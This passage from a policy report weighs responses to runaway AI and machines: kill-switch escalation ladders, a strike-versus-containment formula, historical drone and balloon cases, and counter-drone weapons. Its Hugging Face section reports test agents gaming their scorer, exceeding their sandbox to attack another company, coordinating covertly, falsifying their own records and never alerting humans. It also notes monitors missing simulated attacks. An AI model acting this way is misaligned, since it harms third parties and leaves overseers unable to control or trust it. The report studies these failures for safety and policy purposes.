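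Circuit breakers suit accidents that happen because systems interact too quickly or depend on each other too closely. People set the conditions for the cutoff in advance, so nobody has to approve it when it happens. Gruetzemacher wants breakers in individual facilities, in national networks and eventually across borders. If a breaker fails, he wants the system to be left disconnected.

Research on industrial accidents gives his argument some support. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Operators of such systems have little time to react and may not understand what is going wrong. Jackson expects AI agents to cause "normal" accidents of this kind, because companies are adding them to systems that were already complex. If so, a cutoff that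 works before anyone understands the fault is very useful.

This scheme is a poor fit for one of Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, the gradual loss of control that could follow if people relied on AI for years and forgot how to manage without it. No single event in such a decline would trip a breaker, and a quick reset would not restore the lost skills.

People facing an AI that resists have to choose each measure deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that the system is safe. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures for both kinds of crisis into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

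| Class | Extent | Against an accident | Against an AI that resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated software environments, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using another AI against it |
| 1 | Significant limits on data centers, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, a coordinated international response |
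| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

An accidental crisis can look at first like one in which an AI is resisting containment. In one of Gruetzemacher's accidental scenarios, several AI systems interact in a way that resembles an attack, although none of them intends one. A sensible compromise would be to let the circuit breaker trip whatever the cause, but forbid anyone to reset it until investigators have ruled out resistance by an AI.

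Electricity grids already combine automatic cutoffs with human decisions. When the frequency of the Texas grid falls too far, equipment automatically disconnects some customers. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) instructs the grid's control room operators to then order further cuts if there is still too little capacity to restore the frequency.

Gruetzemacher believes governments could introduce circuit breakers now without losing much political support, but recent proposals have made little progress. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on September 16, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would have developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, is still a bill. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government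 rejected calls for a kill switch. Companies could still install circuit breakers in their own facilities without waiting for a law.

### Why each step has to hold, and who approves the next

Gruetzemacher would keep each step in place until checks show that neutralization has succeeded, because lifting containment earlier would restore the conditions in which the crisis began. Disconnecting a data center may take minutes, but confirming that the danger has passed could take weeks. Officials who reconnected it before then would have accepted the losses from the shutdown and gained little except time.

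After an accident, neutralizing the AI may only require disabling the mechanism that several programs used to coordinate. Gruetzemacher would then restart the systems and keep them in a restricted "safe mode" until checks were complete. Verifying that an AI has been neutralized is much harder if it resists, because it is harder to show that a program is absent from a large network than to show that it is present. He thinks replacing the computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the program was gone, but doubts anyone would do this unless the damage were already close to existential.

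Keeping each measure in place until investigators verify that no threat remains reduces the danger of stopping too soon, but it also makes every step more disruptive. Shutting down a network for two days is a different decision from starting a shutdown that may last until verification is complete. Before imposing a measure, officials should therefore estimate how long verification will take, and they should prefer measures they can sustain for that long.

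Gruetzemacher wants more senior approval for harsher measures because a wrong decision would hurt more people. A facility manager can reasonably accept the risk of closing one server room by mistake. He requires the highest level of political authorization for the highest class of measures, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

He says less about who would carry out the lower steps. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, partly fill this gap with a sequence of six steps. First, the AI's developer and the company using it watch for trouble. Next, the developer or a cloud provider cuts off the system's network access and credentials, and then the developer shuts down the model. The data center's operator can close the building. If none of that happens, the authorities can compel network companies to disconnect the system, and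 finally a utility, grid operator or government can cut the electricity. Cutting power comes last because Colgan and colleagues consider it the least precise and most costly measure.

Private companies control the first four of those steps. Gruetzemacher similarly concludes that, without much stronger regulation, only AI developers are likely to stop a resisting system while closing one facility would still be enough. By the time a government is considering force, the easiest opportunities to stop the system have probably passed.

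Neither ladder has a clear place for a conventional airstrike. Gruetzemacher mentions weapons only at the top, where he says a nuclear weapon, or a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse like the one Vermeer assessed for RAND, might have the effect of a Class 2 shutdown. A missile that destroyed a single data center would be Class 0 judged only by the infrastructure affected, but it might also kill the staff and start a war. Anyone who uses these classes to decide on lethal force therefore has to assess the danger to life and the risk of retaliation separately, and set the level of approval accordingly.

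### One incident through the three classes

Suppose an AI agent running in one data center orders medicines for a chain of pharmacies. One morning it starts canceling deliveries without being asked, and it continues after an employee tells it to stop.

The pharmacy company and the data center operator can justify a Class 0 response with very little evidence. Logs showing that the agent exceeded its instructions and ignored a stop command would be enough, because a mistaken shutdown would only make deliveries late for a day or so. They should cut the agent's network access as well as stopping the program. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in August 2026, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, which also warns that stopping an agent may not cancel instructions it has already sent. Staff would have to check the suppliers' systems before deciding the problem was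 over.

Now suppose that hospitals in several regions find that their orders are being changed too, and that the activity comes from machines outside the first data center. Class 1 measures, such as closing part of a cloud service, become plausible. But criminals may be responsible, or the hospitals may all have installed the same faulty update, which would then need to be withdrawn. Investigators would need records from the hospitals and some technical match to the original agent. They would also need to confirm that the agent depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which Gruetzemacher says they must not take for granted. Someone would also have to find out how many hospitals use the same cloud service, because closing it might hurt more patients than the agent has.

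The step up from Class 0 is likely to be large. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too large for one data center will seldom involve just two or three, so officials may have to go from closing a building to restricting networks across a country. A national official would probably have to approve the restrictions, while the first data center stayed isolated.

A Class 2 shutdown would need much stronger evidence. Officials would have to know that the Class 1 measures had been given time to work and had failed. Engineers at water plants and power stations would have to confirm in person that they were losing control. There would also have to be good reason to think that cutting the power would stop the agent. Even then, Gruetzemacher suggests reserving Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. A program that interferes with medicine deliveries would not qualify,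 even if people had died.

The first turn of the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues ran would not have qualified either. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The players looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted to know how to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, and what the side effects would be. Those choices resemble the lower steps of Gruetzemacher's ladder, although uncertainty about further attacks made the players more willing to take aggressive measures.

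### How much evidence is enough

Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class of measures at roughly the damage those measures would cause. This rules out a blackout that kills a thousand people to stop a system that threatens fifty. But officials also have to consider how likely the system is to be dangerous and how likely the measure is to work.

Suppose a blackout would kill 1,000 people and the system, if dangerous, would kill 5,000. If there is a 50 percent chance that the system is dangerous, a blackout that is certain to stop it would save 2,500 lives on average, well above the 1,000 it would take. If the blackout has only a 30 percent chance of stopping the system, it would save 750 on average, fewer than it would kill, and officials should leave the power on. Real estimates would be much rougher, which is one reason to want strong evidence before shutting down anything that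 lives depend on.

Gruetzemacher does not explain how to get that evidence, leaving detection and verification for other work. Yet he says that Class 2 requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and concedes that such verification may not come quickly. He therefore suggests that Class 2 may make more sense as a final measure. Saving it for last reduces the number of mistaken blackouts, but it doesn't help a leader who has run out of other measures and still isn't sure.

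He also suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than smaller ones. That may be true of the damage but is less likely to be true of the cause. The players in the RAND exercise could hardly have missed the attack, but they could not tell from that what had caused it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a partial remedy. It proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception, and advises organizations to agree on their responses before a system crosses a critical threshold. A developer could use the signs to justify an early Class 0 response, but they would be much less useful to a prime minister deciding whether a program had spread so far that only a blackout could contain it.

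### A ladder built for human opponents

Gruetzemacher takes the idea of an escalation ladder from Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear crises between governments. In their work, each step shows resolve while leaving the opponent a way to back down. A runaway drone with a broken antenna cannot understand such a signal. An advanced AI might, but nobody knows whether it would respond as a threatened government does.

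Gruetzemacher anticipates this objection in a footnote, saying that his ladder is less about signaling than about proportionality and authorization. Those two purposes are enough to justify having steps, but without signaling there is less reason to climb them slowly. A pause that might lead a human opponent to reconsider may only give a machine more time, so pausing is worthwhile only if officials learn something from it or use it to protect people. If they already have strong evidence for a Class 1 response, proportionality doesn't require them to try Class 0 first.

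He returns to deterrence later in his paper, suggesting that a resilient society and a credible threat of shutdown might discourage an AI considering a takeover. This could only work on an AI that weighs the likely outcome, and he offers no evidence that any AI would be deterred.

Speed is a bigger problem. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. Officials who spent that period on closer monitoring would be following the ladder, but they would lose their best chance to stop it. He accepts that some crises may move too fast for humans to decide what to do, and for extreme ones he considers automatic breakers with very high thresholds, or standing instructions to shut down infrastructure if nobody can reach the people in charge. But he also thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable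 for Class 2, because a false alarm would be so destructive.

Speeding up the lower steps would be safer. Data center operators could have standing permission to isolate a suspicious system without calling anyone. For AI that controls physical equipment, *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to begin a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. Some people would misuse it, as some do with emergency controls on railways, where the law punishes people who activate them without reasonable cause.

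Colgan and colleagues conclude that under current American law, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power at short notice. If companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues expect legal obstacles to matter less in a civilizational emergency, when officials might disregard them. The delay would matter most with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, where cutting the power would also be most useful.

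### Making a shutdown easier to survive

Gruetzemacher recommends above all that policymakers invest in resilience. Part of this is security engineering that keeps containment possible. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their authorization, and power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that software cannot override. The rest is preparing society for the shutdowns, with backup power and reserves of food and medicine.

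He argues that leaders who expect a blackout to kill large numbers of their own citizens will hesitate to order one, even when they should. If hospitals can keep working and people can still get food, the same order does less harm, and leaders are more likely to give it in time. Unlike a missile strike, resilience also helps before anyone has identified the attacker. A generator helps a hospital whether an AI, a foreign government or a storm has cut its electricity. The RAND players made a similar judgment when they asked for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

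*The Law of Stop* would make some of this a legal duty. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain essential services when someone stops the AI they use. Existing rules on emergency operations and recovery do not require them to be able to do so. The authority ordering the shutdown would also need a fallback, so that it did not depend on the system it was trying to stop.

Governments already do some of this for electricity. The UK government's guidance on supply emergencies (2026) describes planned disconnections on a rota, with special treatment for protected sites, and a crisis committee usually chaired by the prime minister or another senior minister. NESO, Britain's grid operator, is preparing for a new standard on restoring power, due to take effect in December 2026. These arrangements would make a deliberate power cut less chaotic. But the rota is for shortages that arise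 and pass within a day. Gruetzemacher's rule would keep the power off until investigators had verified that the threat was gone, and even a hospital that can manage overnight may be unable to cope if that takes a month.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that backups can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but that extra copies of a dangerous process make that process harder to interrupt. A hospital should be able to fall back on staff and simpler equipment rather than on a second copy of the same AI, which could have the same fault.

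Making shutdowns easier to order also raises the risk of ordering one by mistake. That risk is acceptable for brief, local measures, where a false alarm does little harm. Resilience should reduce the harm from a national blackout, but it should not much lower the standard of evidence for ordering one, because people would die even in a well-prepared country.

Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, but parts of his paper suggest otherwise. He writes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, yet no state has acted on their findings. He is also unsure which organization could manage the security engineering he wants. Jackson offers governments a more self-interested reason to invest in resilience. He argues that countries that limit the damage from AI accidents could eventually overtake those that developed the technology first, because they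 would keep more of its benefits. Most of the accidents he has in mind are much less severe than a catastrophe, so a government could accept his argument without believing that an AI will ever escape.

Resilience does little for people in the path of an armed drone, who need someone to stop it before it reaches them. Even in the short crisis over a Reaper drone in 2009, the response came in steps. The crew first tried to regain control, but they failed and a fighter had to shoot the drone down.

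## What waiting costs and what study yields

The fighter fired on that Reaper when nobody could contain the drone any longer, so firing gave up very little. Officials who can still contain a system have a harder choice, because they must weigh the danger a strike would remove against the harm it would do and the knowledge it would destroy.

### A simple comparison

The comparison below is an illustration written for this report. Officials have found a system that may be dangerous. They can strike it now or contain it until investigators finish studying it.

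| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the system is dangerous |
| L | The loss if it is dangerous and nobody stops it |
| s | The chance that a strike stops it |
| q | The chance that containment holds until the study is finished |
| C | The cost of the strike itself, in harm and escalation |
| V | The value of what study teaches |

A strike costs C whatever the system turns out to be. If the system is dangerous and the strike fails, the full loss follows as well. The expected loss from striking is therefore

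p(1 − s)L + C.

If officials hold the system, they suffer the full loss only if it is dangerous and containment fails, and they gain V from the study. The expected loss from holding is

p(1 − q)L − V.

Striking is better only if it has the smaller expected loss, which works out to

pL(s − q) > C + V.

The left side is the extra protection a strike gives over containment. The right side is what is lost by striking, including the chance to learn.

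Suppose p is 0.2, L is 1,000 and s is 0.9. L can be measured in lives or money, as long as C and V use the same unit. If containment is very reliable, with q at 0.95, the left side is 0.2 × 1,000 × (−0.05), or −10. Striking is then the worse choice, because C and V are not negative. Raising L to a million makes striking even worse, because the loss is much larger and containment protects against it better than a strike does.

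If q is 0.5, the left side is 80. If C is 30 and V is 20, their sum is 50. Striking then has an expected loss of 50 and holding has one of 80, so officials should strike. If C is 60 and V is 40, their sum is 100. Striking then has an expected loss of 80 and holding has one of 60, so they should hold.

A large enough danger (a very large L) therefore justifies an immediate strike only when a strike is more likely than containment to work. The hundred-to-one example used to support early strikes assumed a strike that always works and left out both containment and study (s = 1, q = 0, V = 0). The matching example against containment also assumed a strike that always works, and that it has no downside.

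### What the comparison assumes

The formula assumes that the system is either harmless or dangerous, and that the loss is the same however it escapes. It also assumes that holding the system causes no loss. If containment means clearing a port or closing a hospital network, officials should add the resulting losses to the left side. A month-long shutdown like the one Gruetzemacher considers could make striking the better choice even where containment is reliable.

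V includes only what a strike would destroy. If the system's logs are safe in another building, investigators can read them whether or not officials strike, so V is smaller. The formula also includes all of V even when containment fails halfway through the study, which overstates the value of holding.

It makes the harsher assumption that a failed strike ruins containment. If officials could still contain a dangerous system after missing it, the full loss would follow only if both the strike and containment failed, and striking would be better whenever pLs(1 − q) exceeded C + V. In the worked example with q at 0.95, the left side rises from −10 to 9. Striking would then be better if C + V were below 9, and a large enough L would always favor striking. The result that striking is never better therefore depends on the assumption that officials cannot contain a system after a failed strike.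 That is plausible for a program that could spread after an attack, but much less plausible for a drone that the first missile misses over the sea.

Officials who hold a system may get a second chance too, by striking later if containment starts to fail. If a late strike would work as well as an early one, holding first is always better in this model. Both plans give officials the same two chances to stop the system, but holding first lets them study it and often makes a strike unnecessary. Anyone who wants to strike first therefore has to show that a later strike would be less likely to work, which is the claim made in the closing-window argument.

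A late strike also requires someone to notice that containment is failing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic's automated monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight. The attacks were specially designed, so the detection rate may be higher in ordinary use, but officials should not assume they will get a warning.

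### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provide the best evidence so far about the effects of delay and the value of study in a real loss of control over AI. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on the ExploitGym benchmark. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

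| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board and notices forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which clears the message board, and resumes testing |
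| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks the last of them out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Two weeks passed between the June 27 alert and the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Stopping the test run in June would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results, but all the logs could have been kept. With C and V both close to zero, even a small chance of danger would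 have justified stopping it.

But it's less clear that stopping that run would have prevented the July attack. On July 5, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it had found, yet agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The agents that rebuilt it ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so the tendency was probably in the model and clearing a server could not remove it. This is good evidence that a failure will recur if nobody finds its cause, and it shows that preserving records doesn't help until somebody reads them.

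The delay did limited damage. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which draws on NBC News, Hugging Face later confirmed that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI's slowness also harmed OpenAI itself. In the week after the attack, agents targeted its networks, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

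California has since sued OpenAI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports the state attorney general's claim that the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment. SGGP reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but made only 27 cases public. If the alleged figures are right, anyone outside the company who estimates p from published incidents is working from about a third of the cases.

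### What the records showed

Hugging Face had already learned a good deal from its own side of the attack. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, the company used AI tools to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Its later technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions, yet in it the company described the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent", in the singular.

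OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face through files it had preserved. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew that an attacker had taken them. If the responders had deleted the files as soon as they found them, they would have lost that match. Until then, nobody knew where the attackers were running, so nobody could have deliberately shut them down at the source. In the terms of the comparison, the investigation raised s from close to zero, so waiting can sometimes make a later strike more likely to work.

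The number of agents became clear only in August. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest, so luck may have contributed as much to ending it as any decision.

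The accepted explanation of the motive changed too. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. A week later, Fortune (2026) still described them as looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would reject answers they had not earned by the intended method. An AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. It labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and finding solutions as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not check those labels carefully, and they say that the two motives often overlapped.

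OpenAI's August summary still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but agrees that worry about the scorer kept many agents going for days after they had the right answer. The worry was mistaken, because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used never checked the method. The agents gained nothing on the test by attacking another company.

The difference matters for preventing a repeat. These agents carried on after they had the answers, which suggests they were not seeking answers alone, so hiding the answers better might not be enough. OpenAI also found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones discussed on the board. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, is a simple remedy that nobody could have worked out from the damage at Hugging Face.

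The records also help show whether a system malfunctioned, was taken over by an outsider, or pursued an aim of its own. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and most went ahead anyway, which rules out a simple misunderstanding of the instructions. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. There is no sign that an outsider had hijacked the agents, or that their aim was to harm Hugging Face.

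### How long the study took

These findings took three visits. In late July, Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received some 200 more before they left. In August, after a second visit, they learned that this set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received the nearly complete set, which captured a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. They discovered only then that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 percent of transcripts, which an earlier scan had missed. The falsifications they found were obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

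A government that had demanded an answer after the first visit would have received a much poorer one. Yet even the final report rests on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The company agreed on the questions with the investigators beforehand, limited the dates they could examine, as Fortune (2026) also noted, and could remove confidential details. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their assignment did not include how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR estimated, according to The Decoder, that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

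Almost everything that Wijk and colleagues learned came from records. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The incident is therefore strong evidence for saving logs and weaker evidence for saving the system itself. OpenAI kept the model's weights, encrypted and in restricted storage, and some of the unanswered questions may require running the model again. Preserving records also has some political support, since it is one of the aims of the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

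Containment had a gap even with the owner fully in charge. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still running. Nothing suggests that it did any harm, but a q of 0.95 may be too high for software in the first days, when its owner is still finding out what is running. It is probably too low for an encrypted copy on a disconnected disk.

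OpenAI has since changed its rules so that the response depends less on anyone's estimate of the danger. Responders who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody can test that claim against the real event, and the monitoring has the benefit of hindsight. The pause rule is sensible because a pause does little harm and preserves the evidence.

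### The balloon of February 2023

On January 28, 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. It crossed part of Canada and drifted over the continental United States for several days. President Biden said he told the Pentagon on February 1 to shoot it down as soon as it was safe. His military advisers recommended waiting until it was over water. The balloon was about 200 feet tall, and its payload was roughly the size of a regional airliner, so the wreckage could have killed people on the ground. On February 4, an F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina.

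C and V are fixed numbers in the comparison, but here both improved as the balloon drifted east. A strike over the sea endangered fewer people, and the payload fell into shallow water, where divers could reach it. The Navy finished recovering the debris in about two weeks, and FBI technicians examined it. While the balloon was still aloft, American U-2 aircraft also photographed it, and the State Department said the images showed antennas suited to intercepting communications.

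Waiting gave the balloon more time near sensitive sites, including a nuclear missile base in Montana. The Pentagon said it had taken steps to limit what the balloon could collect, but how well they worked is disputed. In April 2023, NBC News cited officials who said the balloon had gathered intelligence from several military sites. In June, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had assessed that the balloon collected nothing while over the United States. China has always said the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, later accepted that winds might have carried it there but still called it a spy balloon. Most of what the FBI learned remains secret, so outsiders can't estimate V.

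The next shootdowns make the case for patience look stronger. Between February 10 and 12, American fighters shot down three smaller objects over Alaska, Canada's Yukon territory and Lake Huron. Officials said the objects were flying low enough to endanger civilian aircraft, which was a better reason for haste than they had had with the balloon. A few days later, Biden said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The searches ended soon afterward without identifying any of them. Shooting the objects down removed a possible hazard to aviation, but nobody could then establish whether the hazard had been real.

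The balloon was a favorable case for waiting because it moved slowly along a path that forecasters could predict and carried no known weapon. Observing an armed drone for several days would have been far more dangerous.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that had come down on its territory largely intact. This time the owner's adversary held the machine. The grounded, unarmed aircraft was not going to escape, so containment was easy and Iran could only gain by studying it.

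For the United States, V had the opposite sign, because anything Iran learned about the drone's sensors or its radar-evading shape was an American loss. According to newspaper reports, American officials considered sending a team to recover or destroy the drone, or bombing it from the air. They decided against all three because Iran might have regarded any of them as an act of war. The drone threatened nobody, so pL was close to zero and officials had to weigh the secrets at stake against the risk of a wider conflict. Former vice president Dick Cheney argued that President Obama should have ordered an airstrike. Obama instead asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

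It is hard to establish what the United States lost by leaving the drone there, because both sides had reasons to distort the truth. Iran said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically and later recovered data from it. American officials said it had malfunctioned and doubted that Iran could extract much. In 2014, Iran announced that it had flown a copy. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design was largely based on the captured American one. That supports Iran's claim to have learned from the airframe, but it does not settle what Iran recovered from the electronics or how the American drone came down.

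## Standoff weapons against drones, vehicles and ships

American officials considered bombing the RQ-170 when it was already on the ground, so they could probably have hit it. A runaway machine is usually moving, often with people beneath it. The choice of weapon then affects the chance of a hit, what falls on those people and how much of the machine investigators can examine afterward.

### What each weapon does

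*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assesses the options for countering drones. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) covers similar ground for the US Congress in *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Both reports deal with smaller drones, because ordinary air defenses can already handle aircraft as large as a Reaper, and both conclude that no single weapon will stop every drone.

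Most of the figures below come from these two studies. The last column is an inference from how each weapon works.

| Weapon | Published range | Cost per shot | Danger to people below | What investigators may recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Short | $80 to about $200 a round | Debris and rounds that miss | Wreckage |
| Guided rockets | Longer than guns | About $25,000 | Debris and rockets that miss | Wreckage |
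| Missiles | About 6 miles for small ones, far more for the largest | About $125,000 to $6 million | Debris and missiles that miss | Scattered wreckage |
| Interceptor drones | About 6 miles | Usually more than a rocket and less than a missile | Debris from both drones | Wreckage, perhaps in larger pieces |
| Lasers | Short, and shorter in bad weather | A few dollars of electricity | The falling drone and any stray beam | Much of the machine, after a fall |
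| High-power microwaves | A few kilometers | Mostly electricity | Falling drones and damage to nearby electronics | The body, with damaged electronics |
| Jamming or takeover | 1 to 2 miles for jamming | Almost nothing | Little, if the drone lands itself | Often the whole machine |

A gun fills the drone's path with projectiles. The Land-Based Phalanx, which the US Army uses against mortar shells and rockets as well as drones, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. At $80 a round, it uses $4,000 to $6,000 of ammunition a second, which is still cheap compared with a missile. CBO warns that unguided projectiles that miss fall back to earth and could hit civilians.

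Sensors on board or on the ground guide a missile, so it needs far fewer attempts to hit its target. The price rises steeply with range and precision. A shoulder-fired Stinger costs about $480,000, and the SM-6 that destroyers carry costs almost $6 million. Longer range is worth the price when people are at risk, because a commander who can hit a drone early has more choice about where it comes down. But missiles carry a high risk of harm near civilians, according to CBO.

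Guided rockets are a cheaper compromise. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* puts the laser-guidance kit for one American rocket at $15,000 to $20,000, while Pettyjohn and Campbell put a round at $24,900. *Counter-UAS* also describes a test in which a British Typhoon jet hit a ground target with one, so the same weapon can be used against vehicles.

Interceptor drones ram their targets. They can wait overhead for a threat, and some can switch to a different target after launch. CBO considers them less dangerous to bystanders than missiles because they carry no explosive warhead or rocket motor, although wreckage from both aircraft still falls to the ground. Ukrainian forces have used small piloted drones to ram larger Russian surveillance drones. An interceptor has to be faster than its target, so it is a poor choice against a jet.

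Nets do even less damage. A netted drone falls close to where it was caught, probably in good condition. But the launcher has to be within 300 feet of the drone, so a net is barely a standoff weapon and would be risky to rely on against an armed machine.

A laser burns through part of the drone. CBO says the beam may have to stay on the target for tens of seconds, and a laser can hit only one target at a time. At 20 seconds each, ten drones would take more than three minutes. In that time a Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone that flies at about 115 miles an hour, would travel about six miles. Rain, fog and dust weaken the beam, and a beam that misses could blind someone or damage a satellite.

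The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, notes that American and Israeli lasers are meant to fire for less than ten dollars a shot. But when the US Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the United States spent $3.3 billion on laser and microwave weapons over ten years without getting one system into full operational use. The Pentagon now hopes to field both kinds within 36 months, according to Army Recognition.

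High-power microwaves damage or disrupt a drone's electronics. They cover a wider area than a laser beam, and Pettyjohn and Campbell regard them as the only weapons that can bring down many small drones at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell also call them a last line of defense, because a drone that survives the pulse is already too close for a second attempt. Over a town, disabled drones would fall wherever they were hit, and the pulse could damage electronics that people depend on. Because a drone's electronics hold its software and any record of what it was doing, investigators could recover an intact airframe and still be unable to explain the drone's behavior.

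Jamming drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its operator. The drone then usually flies home, moves to a preset location or hovers. In a takeover, the defender sends commands that the drone accepts as its operator's. The owner is best placed to do this because the drone is built to obey the owner's commands. When either method works, the defender doesn't have to destroy the drone, and investigators can recover it intact.

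Pettyjohn and Campbell write only about aircraft, as does CBO. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in January 2026, reports that some analysts think a laser of around 100 kilowatts could stop small boats as well as drones. Much of what applies to aircraft also applies to vehicles and ships. One large difference is that a truck or boat that loses power does not fall on anyone, so disabling it is safer than disabling an aircraft and leaves more to study. Any missile or gun used against it still endangers people nearby, and a boat can sink with its records aboard or drift, as the Ukrainian naval drone did when it entered Constanța. But boats and trucks are mostly slower than aircraft, which gives the authorities more time to move people away.

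### Why autonomy favors physical destruction

Jamming is most useful to people who want to capture a machine intact, but autonomy makes it much less useful. CBO says that jamming would be ineffective against drones that don't rely on a radio link. Russia and Ukraine already have some of these drones, which follow a programmed route or are steered through a thin fiber-optic cable that trails behind them. They are also harder to detect, because radio sensors can't pick them up.

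Jamming a drone over a town is reasonably safe only if the drone's software responds sensibly when it loses its signal. A machine that is out of control may have already lost its signal and failed to respond sensibly, in which case jamming it would only repeat the event that started the crisis.

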